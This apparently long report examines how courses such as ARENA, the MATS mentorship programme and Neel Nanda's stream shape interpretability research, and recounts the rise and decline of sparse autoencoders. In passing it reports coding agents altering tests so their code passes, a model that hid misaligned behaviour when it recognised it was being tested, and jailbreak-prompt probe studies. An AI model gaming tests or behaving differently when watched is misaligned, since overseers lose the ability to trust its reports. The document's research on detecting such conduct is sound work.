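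| Which heads do the same job in a model with 70 billion weights? | Several data-centre chips and about 20,000 times as much computation |
| When did the circuit form, and what in the training data caused it? | Copies of the model saved throughout training, or the means to train it again |
| Which step in a long chain of reasoning decided the answer? | Thousands of new continuations, and methods that cover more than one pass through the network |

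GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, while Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model with 70 billion weights, has 5,120 (80 layers of 64). Llama therefore has 36 times as many heads to patch, and each run takes about 560 times as much computation because GPT-2 Small has only 124 million weights. A sweep that takes ten seconds on GPT-2 Small would take more than two days on Llama at the same computing speed. Researchers can shorten this a great deal with approximations, but then they have to check those too.

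Limited computing power is a weaker explanation for why researchers neglect training. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) object that most studies of circuits examine one model, often in a single saved version. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small usually doesn't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether retraining the same model from a different random start would produce it again. Small models make such checks easier. Biderman and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained hundreds of them to find out which attention patterns go with which behaviour.

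Nanda's list of 200 problems had a section on training, so there was no shortage of suggestions for studying it. A more likely cause of the neglect is that the usual exercises begin with a finished model and the library is built to look inside it. Biderman and colleagues also blame companies' need to explain why a finished product gave a particular answer. Either cause would lead researchers away from training, so we cannot tell from the neglect alone which matters more.

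Long reasoning is difficult to study because patching examines one pass through the network, which produces only one token. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, choosing each partly at random, and every token affects those that follow. A researcher who changes one sentence therefore has to generate the rest many times to see what usually happens. Testing 100 sentences with 100 continuations each takes 10,000 continuations for a single problem. In his 2025 guide, Nanda said the field was neglecting reasoning models, even though all the leading systems were reasoning models by then.

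### What ARENA added in 2026

ARENA began teaching the subject a few months later. On 27 February 2026, McDougall's *New ARENA material* introduced eight exercise sets, each taking one or two days. In the set on reasoning, students repeat a study that regenerated parts of a model's reasoning to find the steps that mattered. In another, they build an investigator, an AI system that talks to a model at length to draw out bad behaviour. A third uses small model organisms to study why training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general.

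McDougall recommends only one earlier set, on building a transformer, as a prerequisite for all the new ones, though an introduction to interpretability helps with some of them. A newcomer can now reach current research without studying how GPT-2 Small predicts whether a sentence ends in "Mary" or "John".

In January, ARENA's interpretability week covered probes, superposition, sparse autoencoders and the name-completion circuit. By June it had added attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another as a model produces an answer, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. ARENA says that AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months. Other courses have changed too. MAIA, a student group at MIT, teaches attribution graphs and probes, and ends the session with Nanda's argument that interpretability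 will never reliably catch a deceptive AI.

Biologists waited much longer for standard materials. The Cold Spring Harbor manual came out in 1982, nine years after researchers first joined DNA from a bacterium with DNA from a more complex organism. A course is less likely to keep a field on old questions if its writers can revise it within months.

Revising a course rapidly makes it more dependent on whoever produces the newest research. Three of the five sets in ARENA's new alignment science chapter draw directly on Anthropic's alignment blog. If students then take up those topics, the change will look like an effect of the course, although it began with Anthropic's choice of what to study.

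The new material also made it possible to measure ARENA's influence. The January and June groups took the same course and were selected by the same criteria, but only the June group had the new exercises. If that group goes on to do much more work on reasoning than the January group, the exercises may be the reason. The comparison would be imperfect because the June group had nearly twice the share of doctoral researchers and the field had changed in the meantime. Tracking people who entered the field at the same times by other routes would help separate the course's influence from the effect of changes in the field.

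### Do AI assistants make unfamiliar methods cheap?

ARENA used to advise students to do the exercises without AI help, so that they would understand every calculation. McDougall now leans towards recommending that more people use AI to move faster, and write by hand only what seems worthwhile. By 2025, Nanda had noticed that the newcomers he supervised had become much better within six months, and he gave better AI models a good part of the credit. One newcomer took a day to build a working agent that compares two models.

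If AI can write the code for any method, a newcomer has less reason to choose the one they already know. Suppose two projects each need two weeks of thinking and testing. The familiar method takes one more week to set up and the unfamiliar one takes six, so the projects last three and eight weeks. If an AI assistant does four fifths of the setup, they last 2.2 and 3.2 weeks. The unfamiliar project then takes about 1.5 times as long as the familiar one, down from 2.7 times.

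An assistant helps less with the other obstacles. It can't supply the chips for a large model or an audience for an unusual result, and it may make checking harder. McDougall wrote in February 2026 that agents were very good at producing a decent first version of the code and tests for it, but that when asked to keep improving the code, they might change the tests so that it passed. Agents have improved since then, but researchers trying an unfamiliar method are still the least likely to notice such a mistake. One of the new ARENA exercises addresses this by having students work out why an experiment failed.

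The available figures on learning are hard to interpret. ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone. For interpretability, the average fell from 3.5 weeks in autumn 2025 to 3.2 in January 2026 and 2.4 in June, even though the material had grown. Differences between the groups, or the fact that some people in June did not finish the interpretability material, are at least as plausible an explanation as better AI tutors. Better tutors should also have lowered the estimates for other subjects, but between January and June the estimate for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 weeks to 3.3, and the estimate for the basics of neural networks rose from 1.6 to 2.6.

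AI assistants could also increase use of the standard package. They probably write better code for a library with many public examples than for one with few. Nanda shares files of papers and library code for newcomers to give to an AI model, and ARENA's new website lets readers load its exercises into a model to start a project. An assistant given the TransformerLens documentation is likely to suggest an experiment that uses TransformerLens.

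On balance, AI assistance probably makes researchers less likely to stick with familiar methods, because set-up was such a large part of the effort of switching. The questions that remain hard to study will be those that need a lot of computing power or that nobody yet knows how to turn into an experiment.

### The case for shared tools

Shared tools also affect who can enter the field. StefanHex, a participant in the winter 2022 MATS programme, wrote a TransformerLens tutorial meant to get readers started on practical research in a weekend. Without such a library, newcomers would first have to write and debug the underlying code themselves, and engineering skill would probably matter even more for entry. The standard package may therefore reduce selection for engineering skill while also shaping how newcomers are trained.

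Using a common model makes results easier to compare, as the phage treaty did for research on viruses. GPT-2 Small allows even closer comparison because every copy has identical weights, so a disagreement about a circuit can't come from a difference between the models.

Researchers may develop methods that work well only on one famous example. To reduce this risk, the researchers who built a public benchmark for circuit-finding methods chose four tasks. They included name completion and arithmetic because others had studied them thoroughly, and two sets of multiple-choice questions for the opposite reason. They also kept some of the test data private so that people could not tune their methods to it.

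Some of what newcomers learn from GPT-2 Small seems to apply to other models. Biderman and colleagues describe a study that followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. The general mechanism stayed much the same, but the particular neurons changed considerably. A beginner who has finished the patching exercise could test this by repeating it on GPT-2 Medium, which in TransformerLens mostly means changing the model name.

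## Mentors and the choice of projects

A newcomer who can patch GPT-2 Medium still has to choose a research question about it. At MATS, a mentor nearly always helps make that choice. In what MATS calls a "chain of trust", its staff choose advisers, the advisers rate prospective mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. Each step can change how many people work on interpretability.

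### From application to stream

For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants. After a central review, 804 of them could apply to mentors' streams. Mentors then ranked 189, and 126 received offers.

According to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, 604 of the 804 applicants applied to at least one interpretability stream, and 699 applied to at least one stream that tests models for dangerous capabilities. At least 499 therefore applied to both, and their eventual topic depended a good deal on which mentors wanted them.

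Interpretability mentors mostly wanted applicants who were strong in mathematics. An applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream, whereas the same advantage in software engineering multiplied the odds by only 1.1. These estimates are rough because the interpretability streams ranked only 41 people. MATS (2026) also found that in three earlier cohorts, coding-test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, so the test apparently selected for different qualities from the ones mentors valued.

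Mentors can also help a fellow keep an old speciality. MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport* describes a mathematician with a doctorate in geometric group theory who joined a theoretical stream in summer 2024. He worked partly with category theory, a very abstract branch of algebra. A mentor who studied activations in language models would probably have asked him to learn something else.

Chance also plays a part. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant for the same cohort describes interviewing with 12 of the 40 mentors and receiving offers from five. With the same education, this person could have spent that summer on any of five lines of research. Following many such people would be a good way to measure a mentor's influence, but it was unusual to have so many choices, and this applicant turned down all five offers for another opportunity.

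### Who decides on the project

In a survey MATS ran in winter 2023–24, fellows most often said that mentors had shaped their projects. Some mentors went further and assigned a topic or presented a list of topics.

Streams still differ this much in how projects are chosen. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on defensive cybersecurity set the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A biosecurity mentor lets a fellow propose almost anything related to the field, as long as both agree it is useful and feasible. At ARC, which takes a mathematical approach to explaining neural networks, mentor and fellow discuss several projects and settle on one that suits both ARC's goals and the fellow's preferences.

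The largest streams match fellows with mentors through project pitches. According to MATS, in summer 2026 dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects at a session run by Anthropic. Fellows had about a week to try some of the projects before submitting their preferences. From the second week, each fellow worked with the person who had pitched the project. Fellows could also pitch their own ideas, but a newcomer with a week to prepare was competing with people who may have been thinking about their proposals for months.

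A fellow who picks from 30 pitches has a real choice, but the people who wrote the pitches mostly work for a handful of employers and are likely to propose what those employers need. A survey a month later would show that the fellows cared about these problems, and it would be easy to mistake the effect of employers' demand for a preference the fellows had brought with them.

### Meetings, papers and the extension

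Fellows work full time and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow reported two hours of contact with a mentor each week, about a twentieth of a working week. Mentors therefore influence projects mostly through a few decisions, such as which question to ask, when to drop it and what counts as good evidence.

MATS also employs research managers to keep projects moving. They check in regularly with fellows about progress and obstacles, and pass on what the mentor needs to know. They seldom choose topics, though a fellow who is unhappy with a topic may tell a research manager before telling the mentor.

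Halfway through the programme, fellows have traditionally submitted a research plan. In winter 2023–24, former fellows marked these plans out of 100, with 20 points for explaining which danger from AI the project addressed, 40 for explaining how the work would reduce it, and 40 for the planned activities and results. This scheme is reasonable for a safety programme, but it favours questions with an obvious use. Someone who simply wants to know how a network represents grammar would struggle to earn the first 60 points.

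Fellows present their results at a closing symposium, and many later write a paper. Mentors in that winter cohort thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could publish as first author at a leading conference within a year.

MATS offers an extension partly because a conference paper usually takes longer than the 10 to 12 weeks of the main programme. Extension fellows receive $7,680 a month, plus money for computing, and MATS accepts more than 80% of applicants. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's earlier work.

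The extension makes the first choice of project more important than it looks. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. If three quarters of fellows stay for an extra 26 weeks, that adds an average of 19.5 weeks to the initial 12, or 62% of the total. Someone who extends for a full year could spend the rest of a 64-week programme on a question chosen in the second week. MATS expects fellows to work more independently during the extension, and they may change topic, but they would have to abandon a half-written paper and would need support from the mentor whose project they were leaving.

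### How many mentors, and on what

MATS ran its first full-scale programme in summer 2022 with seven mentors. It had 17 the following winter (MATS, *Winter 2023*), 57 in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*) and 100 by summer 2026.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Share in interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 | not published |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 | not published |
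| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 | 52% of presentations |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 | not published |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | 18% of mentors, 23% of fellows |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | not published |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 8 of 34 experimental streams |

The average number of fellows per mentor has fallen by almost three quarters, but fellows have been spread unevenly among mentors. In winter 2023–24, Nanda took ten of the 63 fellows. A year later, the median fellow shared a mentor with two others.

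Interpretability grew quickly at MATS and then declined. About a fifth of final projects in summer 2023 involved mechanistic interpretability. By the following winter, 37% of talks did, and 52% involved interpretability of some kind, enough to fill the first day of a two-day symposium. MATS's organisers thought this was too much. They had about 60 fellows in a field that they estimated at 500 technical researchers, and knew that choosing too many mentors of one kind could accidentally steer the whole field. They announced that they would shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control (research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy).

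MATS confirms that it made this change deliberately for the winter 2024–25 cohort. It accepted seven of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors (29%), compared with 61% of applicants in oversight and control and 57% in evaluations. Hostility from rival fields is unlikely to explain the lower rate, because six of the 12 advisers who rated applicants worked on interpretability, and Nanda was one of the advisers. MATS also gave the seven mentors 2.6 fellows each, more than average, so interpretability had a larger share of fellows than of mentors.

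The later figures are harder to compare because MATS now places interpretability in an "empirical" track, which is defined by its experimental methods and also includes control and evaluations. In summer 2026, eight of the track's 34 streams worked on interpretability, not counting Nanda's, which has its own selection process. Interpretability streams ranked 41 (22%) of the 189 applicants ranked by any stream. Both figures suggest a share of about a quarter, similar to that in winter 2024–25.

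Part of the fall from 52% may come from the change in measure, since a talk on oversight can feature some interpretability. A smaller share of a larger group can be about as many people: 52% of 63 is 33, and a quarter of 120 fellows is 30. The gap between cohorts is also shorter now. The autumn 2026 programme ended on 4 December, and the next begins on 19 January. MATS has probably trained more interpretability researchers in 2026 than in any year when they dominated the programme.

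MATS remarked that its fellows preferred their current research to jobs in government. A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* replied that such interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". The change in the next winter's cohort supports the commenter. Applicants and prospective mentors were still interested in interpretability, but MATS offered fewer places for it.

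### Nanda's stream

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, more than half the size of the programme's summer 2025 cohort. His supervision begins with the five-week exploration phase described earlier. For summer 2026, this phase ran online from 2 February to 6 March, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*.

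The first three weeks are part time and mostly unstructured. Participants read, attend talks and work with one another on projects that last a few days each. A two-week sprint then largely determines who continues. The chosen pairs work in person for 12 weeks, with a 90-minute check-in each week, and write a paper.

Nanda's stream influences more people than those it accepts. Of the participants who did not get through in one round, five found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now leads a team under Nanda at DeepMind, has his own MATS stream and interviews sprint participants whom Nanda does not accept. By 2025, seven of Nanda's former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at the British government's AI Security Institute.

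Nanda thinks a supervisor's main job is to supply research taste until fellows have developed their own. Taste takes a long time to develop, but an experienced person can apply it quickly, so he recommends learning it partly by imitation. In one exercise, the learner paraphrases the mentor's reasoning and asks the mentor to correct any mistakes. Someone who does this every week can soon predict which ideas the mentor will like.

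This feedback is fast, but it measures agreement with the mentor. If Nanda is wrong about a line of research, a fellow who has learned to predict his opinion will be wrong too. He acknowledges part of this problem, warning newcomers that many mentors are not great researchers and may have poor taste.

### A simple model of how topics spread

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A field has ten mentors, six working on topic A and four on topic B. Each mentor trains four people, and a tenth of all trainees become mentors. Of these new mentors, 80% keep the topic they learned and the rest switch to the other.

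A's mentors train 24 people, so on average 2.4 become mentors. B's train 16, so 1.6 do. The number of new mentors working on A is

*0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 2.24*

The field now has 14 mentors, of whom 8.24 work on A, so A's share has fallen from 60% to 59%. A majority does not grow automatically, because the larger topic has more people to lose. After five such rounds A would still have about 55% of mentors, and its share would eventually fall to half.

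If A's mentors each train eight people while B's still train four, A's mentors produce 4.8 new mentors, and *0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 4.16* of the newcomers work on A. A's share of mentors rises to 10.16 out of 16.4, or 62%. If this continued, the share would settle at about 69%. MATS has sometimes favoured experienced mentors in this way. When money was short in winter 2023–24, it was willing to give an experienced mentor four fellows before giving a less experienced one any.

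Mentors can have a much larger effect by changing what they work on. If two of the six people working on A switched to B, A's share would fall from 60% to 40% before anyone had trained a new mentor.

The model leaves out people who become mentors without training in the programme, although MATS reports that 16 of its mentors in winter 2023–24 were new to mentoring there. It also leaves out retirement, new results and fellows' choice of mentors. A fellow who already liked topic A and picked a mentor for that reason would count as keeping the topic, even though the training had not caused this.

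Most importantly, the model leaves out the selection of mentors. If MATS had accepted the same proportion of mentor applicants from every area in winter 2024–25, about 28% of its mentors would have been in interpretability, but only 18% were. A single round of selection therefore lowered the share by about ten percentage points, while a round of training in the model changes it by one or two.

### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

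The best evidence on how much leading researchers shape a field comes from the life sciences. A topic's popularity and its leader's influence normally rise together, so it is hard to tell which causes which. A leader's early death helps separate the two because its timing has little to do with how well the topic is going.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin used this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who had died while still active in research. They defined small fields around each scientist's recent papers, using an algorithm that finds articles on similar subjects. They then compared these fields with similar ones whose leading scientists had lived, leaving out the eminent scientists' own papers.

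After a scientist died, their former collaborators published fewer papers in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, which offset the collaborators' decline within roughly five years. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and they drew on different earlier research. Most came from people outside the field, and few came from the scientist's established rivals.

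Few of the 452 had been able to block newcomers by controlling grants or journals. Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Outsiders were slower to arrive where the surviving collaborators formed a close group or had influence over funding and publication.

If interpretability works the same way, counting a mentor's fellows underestimates the mentor's influence. A prominent researcher may also affect people who never apply, because they conclude that the important questions are taken or that their approach would not be considered. None of MATS's figures would include these people.

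The effect is probably weaker in interpretability. A biologist may need years of funding to enter a new area, whereas someone with a laptop and a free model can publish a challenge to Nanda's work online within weeks. Nanda also invites such challenges and tells applicants he is most pleased by results that surprise him. The study, moreover, measured who published in a field after its leader had gone, not whether students kept to a mentor's topic.

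### What trainees keep from their mentors

Studies of academic genealogy, which link researchers to the people who trained them, come closer to answering that question. In *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) assembled genealogical data on nearly 40,000 scientists who published in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They compared students of mentors who would later win a major prize with students of mentors who had similar track records at the time but never won one.

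Students of the future winners were two to four times as likely to reach the top of their profession, for example by winning a prize themselves. They were also more likely to pioneer topics of their own. Across the whole group, the students who did best worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. The mentors evidently passed on something valuable besides a subject to study.

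Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) reached a compatible result in *Intellectual Synthesis in Mentorship Determines Success in Academic Careers*: researchers were more likely to succeed if their mentors had different expertise and they combined both kinds in their own work. The team studied 18,856 researchers, mainly in neuroscience and related fields, who had one mentor as doctoral students and another afterwards. They compared the language of the trainees' and mentors' papers to measure how similar the two mentors' work was and how much of each the trainee had taken up.

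Neither study yields a figure that could replace the model's 80%. Both were designed to explain success, and we learn little about which topics survive from people who leave research altogether. If anything, the studies suggest that the most influential researchers of the next generation keep their mentors' topics less often than the average trainee does. A topic would then spread more slowly than in the model, since successful researchers train more students.

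The hardest problem in measuring mentors' influence is that students choose their mentors. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Azoulay, Liu and Stuart, 2017) showed that young biomedical scientists picked postdoctoral advisers mainly by location and scientific subject. Those who had worked under patenting advisers became more likely to patent their own discoveries. Since advisers' patenting had played little part in the choice, the scientists probably acquired the habit from them.

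The same reasoning applies to MATS. A fellow who joins Conmy's stream and later works on interpretability may have wanted to do so all along. But few applicants choose a mentor based on how often that mentor compares a new method with a simpler one, or how readily that mentor drops a failing project. If fellows from different streams still differed in these habits several years later, the training they received from their mentors would be the likely cause. Mentors may therefore influence interpretability researchers' working habits more than their choice of topics, although topics are much easier to count.

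### When a mentor changes direction

Nanda's change of mind shows how quickly a mentor can redirect newcomers. In winter 2023–24, participants in his exploration phase read four papers together: the mathematical framework for transformers, the study of the name-completion circuit, the toy models of superposition, and an early successful paper on sparse autoencoders. All four belonged to the ambitious project of reverse-engineering networks piece by piece.

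By 2025 he considered complete reverse engineering more or less hopeless and had lost much of his enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. He told applicants that he would look more favourably on projects that matched his new interests. The description of his summer 2026 stream starts from the problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI and recommends whatever tool fits, such as studying activations or reading the model's written reasoning and changing parts of it.

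About 32 people enter each exploration phase, so Nanda's decision affected the first serious project of several dozen newcomers within a year. Their backgrounds had little to do with the change, since he continued to admit people with all kinds of experience. His reasons were disappointing results from the old approach and promising ones from the new, which are demand effects in the sense used here, although a comparison of fellows from 2023 and 2026 would find a large training effect. In cases like this, mentors pass a change in demand on to people who have not yet read the literature.

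Nanda's former fellows seem to have moved in a similar direction. Conmy's stream tests whether interpretability methods beat simpler alternatives on safety problems, which is close to what Nanda now recommends. But the two also work in the same part of Google DeepMind, so their shared employer could explain the resemblance just as well as the apprenticeship.

Fellows sometimes change what their mentors work on. When MATS asked mentors about the biggest effect of taking part, one named the whole line of work on steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. That work began with fellows studying a network that solved mazes. Another said that a project to benchmark interpretability methods would not otherwise have happened. The programme therefore occasionally adds research questions to the field as well as passing on existing ones. It may also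 displace some research, since about a quarter of mentors said that without fellows they would have spent part of the winter on projects they had no time for while mentoring.

### The case for apprenticeship

Some of this influence helps beginners. They can't look up which experiments are worth doing or whether an odd plot is a discovery or a bug, so they need someone to look at the plot with them. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference one meeting a week made.

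In winter 2023–24, MATS fellows rated their own research taste at the start and end of the programme. The average rose by 1.35 points out of 10 in about ten weeks, though self-ratings may mostly reflect confidence. In a later MATS survey of former fellows, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. The most helpful mentors tended to be experienced, and the least helpful were often short of time.

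The high rating for peers makes it harder to trace a fellow's interests to their mentor. Fellows live and eat together, hear each other's short talks every week and find collaborators in other streams. A fellow might pick up an interest from a peer who got it from a different mentor.

There is also firmer evidence that working with an outstanding researcher matters. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close their research topics were to the scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place, which suggests that losing the scientist's ideas mattered more than losing daily contact.

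Apprenticeship therefore seems worth keeping, but programs can reduce the risk that fellows become copies of their mentors. Liénard and colleagues' results suggest that adding a second mentor with different expertise would help. ARC already lets some fellows work with several people, and some projects in the streams that Anthropic coordinates have co-mentors. For most fellows, though, both mentors would come from the same small field. A neuroscientist or statistician who had never used TransformerLens would be more likely to question what the first mentor takes for granted.

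## The rise and decline of sparse autoencoder research

In 2024 a large part of the interpretability field, from Google DeepMind's team to first-time fellows, was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 DeepMind's team made them a lower priority. Researchers published nearly every step with a date, so the episode is a good test of whether courses and mentorship programmes steer the field or only amplify other people's choices.

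### One neuron with several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees this neuron fire learns very little about what the model is processing.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train networks without superposition, but single neurons still had several meanings. They explain why with a toy example. Suppose each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature calls for a different next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word with certainty but has to split its probability evenly among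 three words in the other three quarters of cases, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The team decided to leave the network unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

### How an SAE works

An SAE converts an activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *c*, then tries to rebuild *x* from that list. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used

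*c = ReLU(Mx + b)*  and  *x̂ = Mᵀc*

Each row of *M* is the direction of one feature in the space of activations. The list is longer than *x* because of superposition. Bricken and colleagues, for example, concentrated on an SAE that turned the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

*L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁*

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity term, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant *α* that the researcher chooses. Without the sparsity term, the SAE could mix hundreds of features to rebuild each vector, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons. A larger *α* leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

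The sparsity term also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. Suppose *x* contains a single feature of strength *a*, and the SAE already has the right direction for it. If the SAE assigns it strength *c*, the loss is *(a − c)² + αc*, which is smallest when *c = a − α/2*. With *α* = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 is assigned 0.8, and any feature weaker than 0.2 is assigned zero.

Another distortion, called absorption, arises when one feature always accompanies another, as "starts with S" accompanies "snake". If their directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, two separate entries add 2*α* to the sparsity penalty. A single entry that points halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, about 1.41, so its penalty is 29% lower. Training can therefore fold the first letter into the "snake" feature, while the "starts with S" feature does not activate on the word "snake".

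*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes many attempts to fix these flaws. Gated SAEs determine separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is, JumpReLU SAEs learn activation thresholds, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of features for each input. Researchers could measure a new variant's sparsity and reconstruction error exactly, but it was much harder to tell whether the network itself used the features. Bricken and colleagues had looked for an easy way to measure success and found nothing satisfactory.

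### From two papers to a popular method

Cunningham and colleagues published their sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper in September 2023, and Anthropic's team published theirs on 4 October. Language researchers had used sparse codes before, but both papers drew most directly on Anthropic's earlier work on toy models of superposition, which had listed this kind of decomposition as one of three possible solutions. Lee Sharkey and others outside the company took up the idea, and the September paper built on their work. One of its five authors listed MATS as an affiliation, and others listed EleutherAI, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. A MATS fellow therefore helped introduce SAEs to the field, but the problem came from Anthropic.

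The first results were encouraging but modest. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from texts that activated it, then use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other texts. A feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons and several older ways of decomposing activations, though the advantage nearly vanished in the final layer. SAE features also allowed more precise patching in the name-completion task familiar from beginners' courses. The paper did not compare SAEs with linear probes on a practical task, and SAEs later did badly in such comparisons.

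In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. Cunningham co-authored the Anthropic study, as did Callum McDougall, who writes course material for ARENA. Anthropic also briefly released a version of Claude that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one SAE feature. That year the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

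DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large, free collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Training them took more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so few newcomers could have made their own. Small projects multiplied. On the online forum LessWrong, the posts listed under *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* include an April 2024 post on a new activation function, a June post on how to report performance and an August post that applies SAEs to an image model.

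### The tests of early 2025

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Engels, of MIT, remarked that there were surprisingly few negative results about SAEs on practical tasks. They tested whether SAEs improve probes in difficult conditions, such as when data are scarce or many labels are wrong, and found no consistent advantage. They did this work in Nanda's MATS stream, as they explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They had wanted SAEs to do better, but they write that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong, simple baseline.

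The next month Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported a test on prompts from users who intend harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. The team expected a probe built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar prompts because it would ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

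They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not separate even the training prompts well. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

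Part of the problem was the SAE's reconstruction. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed vectors instead of the originals, the probe's score fell by only 0.0009 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts unusually well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this difference from the data, which probably helped the competing linear probe too. However, Kantamneni and Engels had found such flaws with simpler methods.

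Smith and colleagues said their own result alone would not have made them change direction. But other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering models and for removing knowledge from them, and clear successes were rare. The team lowered the priority of SAE research and speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in it. It kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for investigating unexplained behaviour.

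### The pragmatic turn

Nanda was blunter in his September 2025 guide for newcomers. He warned against a fad for papers, some of them his own, that slightly changed an SAE's design or applied one to a task just to see what happened. He still encouraged people to use SAEs for exploration and to try substantially different ways of decomposing activations.

On 1 December Nanda's team, which had given up on complete reverse engineering, set out an alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, then a proxy task, which is an objective test on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. It advises researchers to try simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. It also advises those who prefer to explore without a proxy task to stop after a fixed period, ideally about two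 weeks, and check whether what they have learned helps with such a task.

The main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests but had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, despite the effort that had gone into them.

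The DeepMind team also criticised its own record, writing that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and would have progressed much faster by judging SAEs on proxy tasks rather than on sparsity and reconstruction error. It felt it had learned little in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. Under the new programme, projects on toy models and GPT-2 Small, which beginners usually practise on, also need stronger justification.

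### SAEs in late 2026

The evidence against SAEs now includes failures on a more basic test, recovering known features from artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on activations built from 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

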